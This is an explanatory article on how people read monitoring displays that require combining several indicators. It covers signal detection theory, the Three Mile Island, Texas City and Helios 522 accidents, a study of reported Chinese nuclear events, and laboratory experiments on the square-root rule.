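# How well people read monitoring displays that require combining several indicators

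## What does it mean to read several indicators together?

A monitoring display is a set of instruments that people use to follow the state of a system they cannot observe directly. Control-room operators, pilots and intensive-care nurses work from such displays, and people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own) now do too. An indicator is any light, gauge, number, sound, label or test result that reports on part of the system. An overseer is the person who watches the indicators and must decide whether to step in.

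Often one indicator isn't enough to tell whether there is a problem. Low flow in a pipe, for example, may be harmless or serious, and only a second indicator can show which. Misreading such combinations has contributed to accidents, which is one reason researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to measure how well people combine readings.

### Integration tasks and focused tasks

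An integration task is a judgement that needs two or more indicators together, while a focused task needs the value of only one. This distinction follows *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989), which gives the example of a display for judging whether an aircraft is about to stall, or lose lift because air no longer flows smoothly over the wings. Three dials show the airspeed, the bank (how far the aircraft tilts to one side) and the setting of the flaps, hinged surfaces that give the wing extra lift at low speed. Judging the likelihood of a stall is an integration task because it depends on all three dials. Reading the airspeed from the same display is a focused task, for which the bank and flap dials are only a distraction.

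Andre and Wickens place tasks on a scale according to how much integration they require, with many tasks between the two ends. In *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Wickens (1991) describes his laboratory's work and puts averaging five changing values at the high-integration end. Noticing that something among the five has gone wrong requires less integration, and identifying which value it was requires even less. A pilot may also have to monitor two unrelated channels, such as the altitude and a radio call, which demands attention but doesn't require combining them.

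A relation between two readings also doesn't make every judgement about them an integration task. The temperature and pressure of gas in a pipe tend to move together, but Wickens and Boles (1983), in *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory*, distinguish this kind of correlation from the need to integrate. The correlation comes from how the gas behaves, while the need to integrate depends on what the overseer is trying to decide, which can change from one minute to the next. For example, a pilot combines airspeed with one set of readings to navigate and with another to judge stability.

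### Four ways in which indicators combine

Indicators may add up as evidence. *A Detection Theory Analysis of Visual Display Performance* (Mabry, 1987) describes a pure case, in which a screen shows several numbers, all from one of two sources, and the viewer must say which. Numbers from one source average 0.85 and numbers from the other average zero, but both scatter so widely (a standard deviation of 1) that any one number could easily have come from either. The best procedure is to sum the numbers and compare the total with a cut-off. A high number strengthens the case for the first source and a low one weakens it, whatever the other numbers are.

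Real indicators seldom deserve equal weight. Wickens weights each one by multiplying its diagnosticity (how well it would separate the two possibilities if it were true) by its reliability (how far the overseer can trust it). On a scale from 0 to 1, an indicator with a diagnosticity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.45. A less diagnostic indicator, at 0.6, gets a higher weight of 0.54 if its reliability is 0.9.

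A different rule applies when a decision requires all of the indicators, or any one of them. An aircraft is ready for take-off only if the doors are shut, the flaps are set and the controls move freely. A building's occupants leave if any one smoke detector sounds. Under such rules, unlike when evidence is added up, a strong reading on one indicator cannot make up for a missing one elsewhere, so correctly set flaps do not offset an open door. A single reading is sometimes enough, and an overseer who sees the open door can rule out take-off without checking the other indicators.

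In other systems, one indicator changes the meaning of another. A conditional indicator is one whose reading the overseer cannot judge as good or bad without knowing something else, often the system's mode. The mode is a setting that changes how the system behaves and so how people must understand its readings. For example, according to *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a guidance document from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a change of mode in a nuclear plant with conventional alarms sets off many alarms that are not meaningful and can mask the ones that require action. These alarms may be working perfectly but reporting a condition that matters in one mode and not in the current one.

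Finally, the answer may be a quantity that someone has to calculate. Whether hot water in a closed circuit is about to boil depends on its temperature and its pressure, because water boils at a higher temperature when the pressure is higher. The boiling point is 100 °C at ordinary atmospheric pressure and about 180 °C at ten times that pressure. Water at 150 °C is therefore about 30 degrees below its boiling point at the higher pressure, but 50 degrees above it at atmospheric pressure. An overseer with two gauges must look up or remember the boiling point for the current pressure and subtract the water's temperature from it. A machine can do the same calculation and display the result as a derived indicator, which is a single value computed from several measurements.

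The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. In the stall task, the danger is calculated by a formula in which it rises with bank and falls with airspeed and flap setting. But Andre and Wickens also made a poor flap setting or a steep bank add more danger at low airspeed than at high airspeed. One reading therefore changes how much the others matter, but never whether they raise or lower the danger.

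### A pump light and a flow reading

A simple example of the conditional case is a pump that pushes water through a pipe. The overseer sees a light that is on when the pump is running and a flow reading that is either low or normal.

| Pump light | Flow reading | Interpretation | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Low | Expected, since nothing is driving the water | Healthy |
| Off | Normal | Water is moving with the pump off | Fault |
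| On | Low | The pump is running against a blockage | Fault |
| On | Normal | Expected, since the pump is doing its work | Healthy |

Suppose the four cases are equally likely. If an overseer checks only the light and sees that it is on, the two lower rows remain possible, one a fault and one healthy, so the chance of a fault is still one half. The same is true if the light is off, and for either value of the flow reading. Any rule based on one indicator alone therefore has an expected score of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Someone who reads both indicators and knows the table scores 100%.

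Adding up the indicators does not work here either. Such a rule would score the light 1 for on and 0 for off, score the flow 1 for normal and 0 for low, multiply the scores by weights *a* and *b*, and signal a fault whenever the total exceeds a cut-off *t*. To catch the blockage, *a* must exceed *t*. To catch the flow with the pump off, *b* must exceed *t*. To avoid signalling a fault when the pump is idle and the total is zero, *t* must be zero or more. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the rule signals a fault when the pump is running normally. Whatever the weights, the rule can get at most three of the four cases right, the same score as an overseer who has learned "pump on and flow low means a blockage" but not the other fault.

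The assumption that all combinations are equally likely usually fails in real systems. Suppose the pump runs 90% of the time, with normal flow in 80% of all cases and a blockage in 10%. In the remaining 10%, the pump is off, and flow is low half the time and normal the other half. An overseer who ignores the light and treats low flow as a fault is then right 90% of the time, but wrong whenever the pump is off. Even an overseer with long experience can keep using a shortcut like this, because it works in most cases.

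### Hits, false alarms and d′

The percentage of correct judgements doesn't show which kinds of error an overseer makes. If two cases in a hundred are faults, an overseer who always answers "healthy" scores 98% but catches no faults. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes four outcomes. A hit is a fault that the overseer reports, and a miss is one that he or she doesn't. A false alarm is a report of a fault when the system is healthy, and a correct rejection is a healthy system judged healthy. The hit rate is the share of faults that the overseer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that he or she reports as faults.

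According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory assumes that an observer reduces all the evidence to a single number, its strength. This number varies between occasions even when the state of the world stays the same. Over many occasions, its values form two overlapping bell curves, one centred at a lower value for the healthy state and one at a higher value for the fault. The observer picks a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "fault" whenever the strength exceeds it.

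The score then depends on two separate things, sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. It measures how well the observer tells the two states apart, and a value of zero means the observer cannot do so at all. Response bias is a tendency towards one answer, and it depends on where the criterion lies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case with a d′ of 2 and a criterion half a standard deviation above the healthy average. The hit rate is 93% and the false-alarm rate is 31%. Moving the criterion up by one standard deviation lowers these rates to 69% and 7%. The observer has become more cautious about reporting a fault but is no better or worse at telling a faulty system from a healthy one.

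To calculate d′, a researcher converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve (z-scores) and subtracts the second from the first: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). In *Sensitivity and Bias*, Georgeson illustrates the value of this measure with an imaginary contest between doctors and a machine at finding tumours in X-rays, half of which contain one. The doctors find 80% of the tumours and raise false alarms on 20% of the clear plates. The machine finds 98% and raises false alarms on 38%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the doctors' d′ is 1.68 and the machine's is 2.36. The machine separates the two kinds of plate better, but its strong bias towards answering "yes" lowers its accuracy to the doctors' level.

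For an unbiased observer facing two equally likely states, d′ converts directly into percentage correct. The criterion lies midway between the averages of the two curves, d′/2 from each, so the chance of a correct answer is Φ(d′/2) in both states, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| d′ | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 84 |
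| 3 | 93 |
| 4 | 98 |

A biased observer with the same d′ gets a lower percentage correct. The machine, for example, had a d′ of 2.36, which would have given about 88% with a neutral criterion. d′ also assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful assumption, and when the widths differ, d′ changes with bias.

The best criterion can be a biased one. Landy derives its position from how common each state is and how serious each error is. For an observer with a d′ of 2 and a fault in one case out of a hundred, if a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, the best criterion is so strict that the observer should miss about nine faults in ten, because loosening it would add more false alarms than hits. If a miss is 99 times as serious as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of faults, and the best criterion is in the middle,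 with a hit rate of 84%. Airport baggage screeners face the same conflict, because bombs are extremely rare and missing one is a disaster.

Sensitivity here always means d′. In medicine, the word refers to a test's hit rate, and "specificity" refers to its rate of correct rejections.

### Not seeing, misreading and miscombining

Suppose that the pump is running, the flow is low, and the overseer does nothing. In signal detection terms this is a miss, which could have several causes. The overseer may never have looked at the flow reading, or may have misread "low" as "normal". The miss is a failure of combination if the overseer read both indicators correctly, as "on" and "low", but concluded that all was well, perhaps because flow is always low when the pump is idle.

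Nuclear power analysts make a similar distinction in human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make errors in running a plant. *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis*, a 2016 review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), separates "detecting and noticing" from "understanding and sensemaking" and looks for the causes of failure in each. An operator who doesn't perceive a reading has failed at detecting, while one who gets both readings right but draws the wrong conclusion has failed at understanding.

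Misreading an indicator and combining correct readings wrongly need different remedies. A larger or better-placed gauge may help someone who overlooked or misread the flow, but it does little for somewho saw the flow and misjudged what it meant. A wrong final answer doesn't show which error occurred. One way to find out is to also ask the overseer what each indicator showed. If the overseer can report that the light was on and the flow was low, the error was in combining them.

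Without that check, errors in reading single indicators can be mistaken for errors in combining them. Suppose an overseer knows the pump table perfectly and reads each indicator correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Misreading one indicator gives the wrong answer, but misreading both gives the right one, so the overseer is right in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. The error rate on the integration task is 9.5%, nearly double the 5% for either indicator, even though the overseer makes no mistakes in combining them.

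Errors in combining indicators can also have different causes. Wickens distinguishes an operator's mental model, which is their lasting knowledge of how a system works, from their mental picture, which is their understanding of its current state. An operator's model of a reactor is the same whether the water level is high or low, but the picture should be very different. An operator who was never taught that flow can continue with the pump off has a gap in the model. One who knows this but still thinks the pump is running several minutes after it stopped has a sound model and an outdated picture.

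## How have misread combinations contributed to accidents?

After a major accident, investigators often reconstruct which readings the operators had and what they concluded from them. Reports on accidents involving a nuclear plant, an oil refinery and an airliner all describe people who noticed important indicators but still misjudged the state of the system.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in Pennsylvania, used water to carry heat away from the reactor core. The water was normally kept at 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure high enough to stop it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, maintained this pressure. Operators used the water level in the tank to judge whether the whole cooling system had enough water. A relief valve at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

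Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed Three Mile Island's steam generators stopped. The cooling water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. Instead it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the cooling water escaped through the valve and a drainage line the operators were using.

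A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light did not show the valve's actual position. Several other indicators could have corrected the mistake, but the crew had another explanation for each reading.

| Indicator | The crew's interpretation | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Relief-valve light | The valve had closed | The power was off, but the valve had stuck open |
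| Rising water level in the pressurizer | The system had plenty of water | The system was losing water, and steam in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer |
| Hot drain pipe leading from the valve | The valve had a small leak, and the pipe was still hot from its brief opening | Cooling water was escaping through the valve |
| Violent shaking of the coolant pumps | The pumps and pipes might be damaged | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

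The pressurizer level was the most misleading of these. It rose at first because pumps were adding water faster than it was escaping through the valve, and then because the remaining water heated and expanded. After five and a half minutes, the pressure had fallen so far that water began to boil in the reactor. Steam bubbles took up space there and forced water into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the system as a whole was running out of water.

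The meaning of the level therefore depended on the pressure. A high level meant that the system was well supplied if the pressure was normal, but if the pressure was falling, it could also mean that the water around the core was boiling away. The operators acted on the level alone. Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut one of them down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He told the Commission that the rapidly rising level had made him think the pumps were adding too much water. Operators were trained to prevent the pressurizer from filling completely, because a full pressurizer would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the system.

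The crew could also see the pressure. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and found the situation very unusual because he had never seen a high level with low pressure. "They have always performed consistently," he testified. If level and pressure had always moved together, watching the level alone would have worked well for years, like treating low flow as a fault when the pump is nearly always on. The crew's error came mostly from a gap in their mental model of the plant, because they had never seen this combination at work or in simulator training.

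The drain-pipe temperature was ambiguous for a different reason. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe was usually hot. One emergency procedure gave 200 °F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130 °F. But the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198 °F and remembered some just over 200 °F. He recalled readings of around 230 °F during the accident, although the recorded temperature reached 285 °F. He attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening and expected the pipe to take some time to cool. This explanation was reasonable at first but became less so the longer the pipe stayed hot.

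Another important combination was pressure and temperature, which together determine how close water is to boiling. The control room displayed both values, but the Commission noted that nothing directly showed when the two together meant that the water was turning to steam. (Regulators later required plants to display the margin to boiling.)

The crew also missed two lights showing that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes, and the Commission concluded that the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The misread pressurizer level did far more harm. The operators shut the backup valve at 6:22 a.m. but did not restart the high flow of emergency water for almost another hour. By then as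 much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. The core was badly damaged, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

Other investigations had blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running, but did not regard the crew's error as the fundamental cause. It also criticised the crew's training, the confusing procedures and the control room. Commission member Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer, added that the plant's instruments had enough range to diagnose the accident, but the control room displayed only part of that range.

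### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated raffinate, a mixture of liquid hydrocarbons, into lighter and heavier parts. They overfilled the tower, and flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares the liquid level shown on the operators' gauge with the actual level, which investigators later calculated.

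| Time | Gauge reading | Level according to the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The gauge's percentages covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so it could not measure levels above about nine feet. It was also miscalibrated, and its reading fell as the liquid rose. A glass window for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to use for years. The operator at the control board therefore had no accurate measurement of the level, however carefully he read the gauge.

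The operator could still have inferred the tower's liquid level from the flows in and out. At 10:10 a.m., the board showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The second figure was wrong, and probably nothing was leaving. The operator had closed the outlet valve because he believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage.

What goes in and doesn't come out must still be in the unit, and engineers call this calculation a material balance, or mass balance. From 9:52 a.m., just after the restart, until 12:41 p.m., when the pressure in the tower rose, 169 minutes passed. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the amount added was:

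20,000 × 169 / 1,440 ≈ 2,350 barrels

That is nearly 99,000 gallons, added while the gauge showed the level going down. The calculation assumes that the feed stayed at 20,000 barrels a day and that nothing left the unit. It also ignores the expansion of the liquid as it warmed and any that collected outside the tower, so it gives the amount added and not the exact level. But it doesn't need to be exact to expose the problem. Even an operator who believed the false outflow reading would have found about 1,870 barrels accumulating:

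(20,000 − 4,100) × 169 / 1,440 ≈ 1,870 barrels

The start-up procedure did not tell operators to make this calculation, explain how to do it or ask them to watch the two flows closely. The board operator also had reason to expect the level to fall, because in his experience it dropped when the pumps at the bottom of the tower started and liquid filled the pipes and other equipment. The night shift had already filled that equipment, but left only a vague logbook entry, which he took to mean that they had added liquid only to the tower. He was therefore wrong about the current state of the unit, although his understanding of how a start-up worked was reasonable.

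An alarm that failed to sound also misled him. The tower had two high-level alarms, and the one linked to the gauge had been on since the night shift. The second was independent of the gauge and never sounded, which he took as confirmation that the level had dropped. Its silence was a conditional indicator, reassuring only if the alarm worked. Investigators later calculated that the second alarm should have sounded at a gauge reading of about 78%, and the gauge had been above that for nearly the whole morning. Anyone who knew this setting could have concluded that the alarm was broken, but the operators didn't know it, and neither the procedure nor the training materials gave it.

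The rising pressure was another warning sign. It reached 33 psi at 12:41 p.m. because the rising liquid was compressing the gas remaining in the system, but the crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it had in earlier start-ups. The operator, by now worried about the lack of outflow, began to open the outlet valve, but no liquid left until 12:59. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower expanded further and spilled over the top at 1:14, six minutes before the explosion. The pressure jumped to 63 psi, and the crew suspected trapped gas, partly because an alarm on a downstream tank had not sounded either.

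The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one. In 15, operators filled the tower beyond the range of the gauge, and in eight they kept it there for more than an hour. They did so because they knew too little liquid could damage the furnace. Management investigated none of the earlier cases. Since each had ended without a disaster, the operators had little reason to think losing track of the level was dangerous.

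Better reading of the flows might have prevented the explosion, but so might correcting several other problems. Supervisors knew before the start-up that the gauge needed repair but postponed the work. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The board operator was also responsible for two other process units. The Board also listed fatigue, poor training and a poorly designed control-board display among the deficiencies.

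### Helios Airways Flight 522, 2005

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca, Cyprus, for Prague by way of Athens. Its cabin did not pressurize as it climbed. Maintenance staff had left the pressurization control on manual, according to Defense Daily's *Helios Crash Report Highlights Hypoxia Born Of Human Error*, and the pilots did not notice this in their checks. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

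The pilots did get a warning. The 737 sounds a horn when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet, meaning that the cabin air is thinner than the outside air at that height. But FlightGlobal's *Similarity of alarm sounds highlighted* reported during the investigation that a horn with the same sound warns pilots on the ground that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, for example because the flaps are in the wrong position.

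The horn was a conditional indicator whose meaning depended on whether the aircraft was on the ground or in the air. The pilots knew they were in the air, but as the aircraft climbed through 16,000 feet, the captain reported a take-off configuration warning to the airline's operations staff, according to *Missed Opportunities* (Lacagnina, 2007). A take-off warning makes no sense in flight, and a safety bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2009) described the crew as having taken it for a false alarm. The pilots may therefore have noticed that the horn did not fit the situation and decided it was faulty. They did not consider that the same sound had a second meaning.

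Other indicators could have helped the crew. FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report* lists the Greek accident board's direct causes, which include the crew's failure to identify the reasons for the horn, a general caution light and an indication that the passengers' oxygen masks had deployed. The horn had two possible meanings, but together with the mask indication it pointed clearly to cabin pressure.

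It is hard to tell how much the shared sound contributed to the error. Both Helios pilots died, so the captain's radio call is the main evidence of how they understood the horn, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could explain afterwards what they had thought. Thin air may also have been impairing the pilots' judgement by the time the captain made the call. Defense Daily reports that the pilots had no common first language and that their poor English made the problem harder to solve. Cyprus Mail's *Summary of the Greek Air Accident Investigating Committee report* also lists deficiencies in maintenance, pilot training and safety oversight.

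According to the US aviation regulator's account of the accident, FAA's *Boeing 737-300*, the crash called into question the assumption that one horn could safely serve both purposes. It led to changes to the 737 cockpit design meant to ensure that crews would correctly identify and respond to the cabin-altitude warning. With a distinct signal for each fault, pilots who may already be short of oxygen no longer have to infer the fault from the phase of flight.

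### Hindsight and missing successes

Accident reports can make the correct reading look easier than it was, because investigators know how the accident ended and can pick out the few indicators that mattered. The Commission wrote that falling pressure and a steady temperature should have "clearly alerted" the Three Mile Island crew to the loss of water. It reached this view during a six-month investigation, but the crew had only minutes, with more than 100 alarms going off. Readers of the report also know from the start that the valve was open, so they can hardly judge how plausible leftover heat in the drain pipe seemed as an explanation at the time.

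Accidents cannot show how often people misread a combination of indicators, because nobody investigates the occasions when they read it correctly. Suppose that 1,000 crews face the same set of readings, 50 misread it, and five of those 50 have an accident. An investigator who studies the five accidents will find a misreading in every one, although 95% of the crews read the indicators correctly. The investigator would find the same thing if 500 crews had misread them and only five had an accident. The Texas City start-up records are unusual because they include uneventful start-ups, but they show what the operators did with the tower, not what they believed about its level.

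It is also impossible to calculate how much of an accident was due to the misreading, because each accident required a technical fault or wrong setting as well as a failure to recognise it. A relief valve that closed properly would have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island, and a correctly set switch would have saved the Helios flight, even if the operators and pilots had combined the indicators just as poorly.

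Earlier incidents provide some evidence that these crews were not the only ones to make such errors. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier warned about a similar incident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He asked that operators be given clear instructions, but they received none. The FAA likewise cites many precursors to the Helios accident and a failure to share safety information among airlines. When different crews make the same mistake, the display or the training is a more likely explanation than one person's carelessness.

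### Reported events at Chinese nuclear plants

Studies of less serious events can cover more cases. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied 59 events that commercial nuclear plants in China reported between 2021 and 2025. Two analysts read each report and decided whether it involved an interface problem (such as an ambiguous indicator, a missing label or a confusing layout), a procedure problem, or both.

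Of the 59 events in the paper, 22 (37.3%) had interface deficiencies. The abstract gives the share for all events as 42.6%, but that is the share for only the less serious of two classes, in which 20 of 47 events had such deficiencies. The total of 47 is also doubtful, because the paper's yearly counts for that class add up to 50.

Neither percentage measures how often people misread combinations of indicators. The interface category includes pressing the wrong button, walking to the wrong equipment cabinet and connecting a badly labelled cable. The paper lists 22 interface events, only seven of them in a main control room. Layout problems were the most common, with nine events, and five events involved unclear or misleading indications of a system's state.

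In one of these five, a procedure required an operator to check that a valve was closed before draining part of the system. The digital display showed the symbol "O", which stood for "open". On the older instruments the operator knew, "O" usually meant closed, as in zero flow, so the operator started the drain and accidentally released water. The plant then replaced the symbol with the words "OPEN" and "CLOSED". As with the Helios horn, the operator noticed the signal but gave it a meaning that was correct in another setting. However, the operator misread a single indicator rather than failing to combine several.

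Xiao and colleagues also examined whether interface problems tended to go together with procedural ones, such as skipped steps or unclear instructions.

| | Procedural problem | No procedural problem | Share with a procedural problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface problem | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| No interface problem | 27 | 10 | 73% |

The odds of a procedural problem were 19 to 3 in the first row and 27 to 10 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2.35. The probability rose only from 73% to 86%, a factor of about 1.2, but the abstract describes the odds ratio as more than doubling the likelihood of a procedural deviation. The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 9.68, which includes 1, the value for no association. The p-value is 0.24, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four if there were no association. The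 body of the paper calls the result exploratory.

The data include only events serious enough to require a formal report, so they would leave out an operator who misread "O" and noticed the mistake a moment later. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat their frequencies as lower bounds. That is reasonable for the number of interface problems but not for their share of all events. The true share could be higher or lower, because plants also fail to report many errors unrelated to displays.

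Hindsight affected the classification too. In one event, a newly assigned operator pressed the wrong button on a crowded panel, and one analyst wondered whether to blame inexperience. The two analysts settled on the interface, partly because the plant had responded by adding barriers and larger labels instead of more training. But a plant may choose a remedy because it is quick or cheap, so the choice is weak evidence of what caused the error. The analysts' initial, independent judgements agreed closely, scoring 0.82 for interface problems on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but they could still have been wrong about the causes.

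To test their explanation, the researchers asked six graduate students with some training in plant operation to check values in a simulator. They built in difficulties like those in the event reports, including similar system names, codes that differed by a single character and related values spread over several windows. The students made 22 errors in 518 checks, a rate of 4.25%. Six of the errors were confusions between similar names or codes, and in four cases the student hesitated for a long time or gave up.

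Xiao and colleagues regard this as evidence that the interface caused the errors. But they describe no comparison with a clearer interface, so it is unclear how many errors the students would have made anyway. They acknowledge that licensed operators might perform differently and that checking values differs from handling an emergency. Most of the checks also seem to have been focused tasks, in which a student had to find the right value and record it correctly. The 4.25% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge what several values mean together.

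## How close do people come to the best possible use of several indicators?

Laboratory experiments can show how well people combine readings in general, which accident reports and event records cannot do. In an experiment, the researcher controls what the indicators show and can calculate the highest score anyone could get from them. This benchmark is the score of an ideal observer, which uses all the displayed information in the best possible way. Even the ideal observer makes mistakes when the indicators are unreliable, so comparing people with it separates avoidable errors from unavoidable ones.

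### The square-root rule

The simplest benchmark is for indicators that add up as evidence, like the numbers on Mabry's screen, which all came from the same source, one of two possible. Suppose there are *n* indicators, each varying randomly and independently of the rest. On each indicator, the two sources' averages differ by δ and the values from each source have a standard deviation of σ, so a single indicator has a d′ of δ/σ.

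The ideal observer adds up the *n* values. The average totals for the two sources differ by *n*δ, because each indicator contributes δ. The scatter grows more slowly, because high and low values partly cancel out. The variances of independent values add, so the total has a variance of *n*σ² and a standard deviation of √*n* × σ. The ideal d′ is therefore:

*n*δ / (√*n* × σ) = √*n* × (δ/σ)

This is the d′ of a single indicator multiplied by the square root of *n*. With a single-indicator d′ of 0.9 and no bias, it gives the following scores.

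| Indicators | Ideal d′ | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 67 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 82 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 91 |
| 16 | 3.6 | 96 |

Each extra indicator helps less than the one before. Going from one to four indicators raises accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while going from nine to 16 adds about five. The gains are smaller if the indicators share a source of error.

To reach these scores, the observer must add the readings together before judging whether there is a signal. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) analyses an observer who instead judges each of two indicators separately and reports a signal if either exceeds the cut-off. Suppose each indicator has a d′ of 0.9 and a neutral cut-off, which gives a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 33%. Using both this way raises the hit rate to 89% but the false-alarm rate to 55%. The d′ rises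 to 1.13, compared with 1.27 for adding the readings. However, the observer is still right only 67% of the time, the same as with one indicator, while adding the readings would give 74%. Separate judgements lose information because a reading far above the cut-off counts no more than one just above it.

Researchers often express the gap between a person and the ideal observer as efficiency, which is the square of the person's d′ divided by the square of the ideal d′. Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of indicators, we can interpret efficiency as the share of the indicators that a person uses. Someone who uses four of 16 indicators perfectly and ignores the others has an efficiency of 25%.

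### Gauges and numbers seen at a glance

In an unpublished study that Mabry describes, Sorkin and Weldon tested how closely people follow the square-root rule. They showed 1, 2, 4, 9 or 16 elements as two-digit numbers, gauges in a line or gauges in a square. When the display stayed on for about a second, people came close to the ideal in every format, but fell slightly short with 9 or 16 elements, especially with numbers. When it stayed on for only 255 milliseconds, scores for numbers stopped improving at around four elements, but the shorter exposure hardly affected scores for gauges in a line. The results for this exposure in Sorkin's *Auditory Pattern Memory* (1987) are averages over only three people.

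Mabry's replication added a line of numbers, so each layout had both gauges and numbers. It also used only positive values. In the original study, numbers from one source averaged zero, so about half were negative, and people could have done fairly well by counting minus signs. Mabry's two sources averaged 1.6 and 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.89. This gives a single-element d′ of 0.9, so the ideal scores in the table above apply.

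Mabry ran two experiments with four people in each. In the first, the spacing between elements was constant, so larger displays covered more of the screen. In the second, the outer elements stayed in the same places and the others moved closer together. Participants practised with displays shown for 1,000 milliseconds before Mabry tested them at 500, 233 and 117. After each display, they saw a blank white screen and then feedback on whether they were right. Mabry left out the 117-millisecond test for numbers because people were only guessing at that exposure.

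At 500 milliseconds, scores followed the square-root rule for small displays but fell below it for larger ones. The differences between formats were clearer at the shorter exposures.

| Format | Where scores levelled off at 233 ms | Where scores levelled off at 117 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges in a line | Still improving at 16 elements | Still improving at 16 elements |
| Gauges in a square | By 9 | By 4 |
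| Numbers in a line | About 2 | Not tested |
| Numbers in a square | About 2 | Not tested |

The pattern was similar for both kinds of spacing and for all four participants. That is a small group, but each person made thousands of judgements, so the individual scores were fairly precise, with standard errors in d′ typically 0.2 or less. Performance with numbers levelled off at about two elements, compared with four in Sorkin and Weldon's study. The missing minus signs or the slightly shorter exposure may explain this.

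Mabry suggests that people did better with gauges because they must decode a number before they can use it, while the height of a bar needs less conversion. Indicators may be easier to read in a line than in a square because there is only one row to scan. But the advantage of gauges may not extend to other tasks. Mabry cites a 1965 experiment in which Lincoln and Cahill found that people noticed out-of-tolerance values faster with numbers than with meters. That task requires less integration because people only need to find one bad value.

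### Which elements people used

A score below the ideal doesn't show how many indicators someone used. Jones gives an example with five equally good indicators and an observer whose d′ is only √3 times what a single indicator would give. The observer may have used three and ignored two, but could also have used all five and given some of them too much weight.

To distinguish these possibilities, Mabry ran a further 1,200 trials per format in the first experiment and 2,000 in the second, always with nine elements. For each position on the screen, Mabry plotted how often a person answered "signal" against the value shown there. The curve rises steeply if the element at that position influenced the answer and is flat if the person ignored it.

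When the numbers were in a line, the three in the middle had most of the influence on people's answers, and the three at each end had little. When the numbers were in a square, one number, usually the one in the centre, clearly had the most influence for seven of the eight people. Many of the gauges influenced the answer in both layouts, although those in the middle of a line still counted somewhat more for six of the eight. People used more of the gauges than of the numbers, even though the gauges were on the screen for only 117 milliseconds, half as long as the numbers.

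These results suggest that a short exposure reduces the number of elements people use but not how well they use each one. Mabry notes that the evidence is incomplete, because this part of the study used only one exposure time for each format. A stronger test would check whether the number of influential elements falls as the exposure gets shorter.

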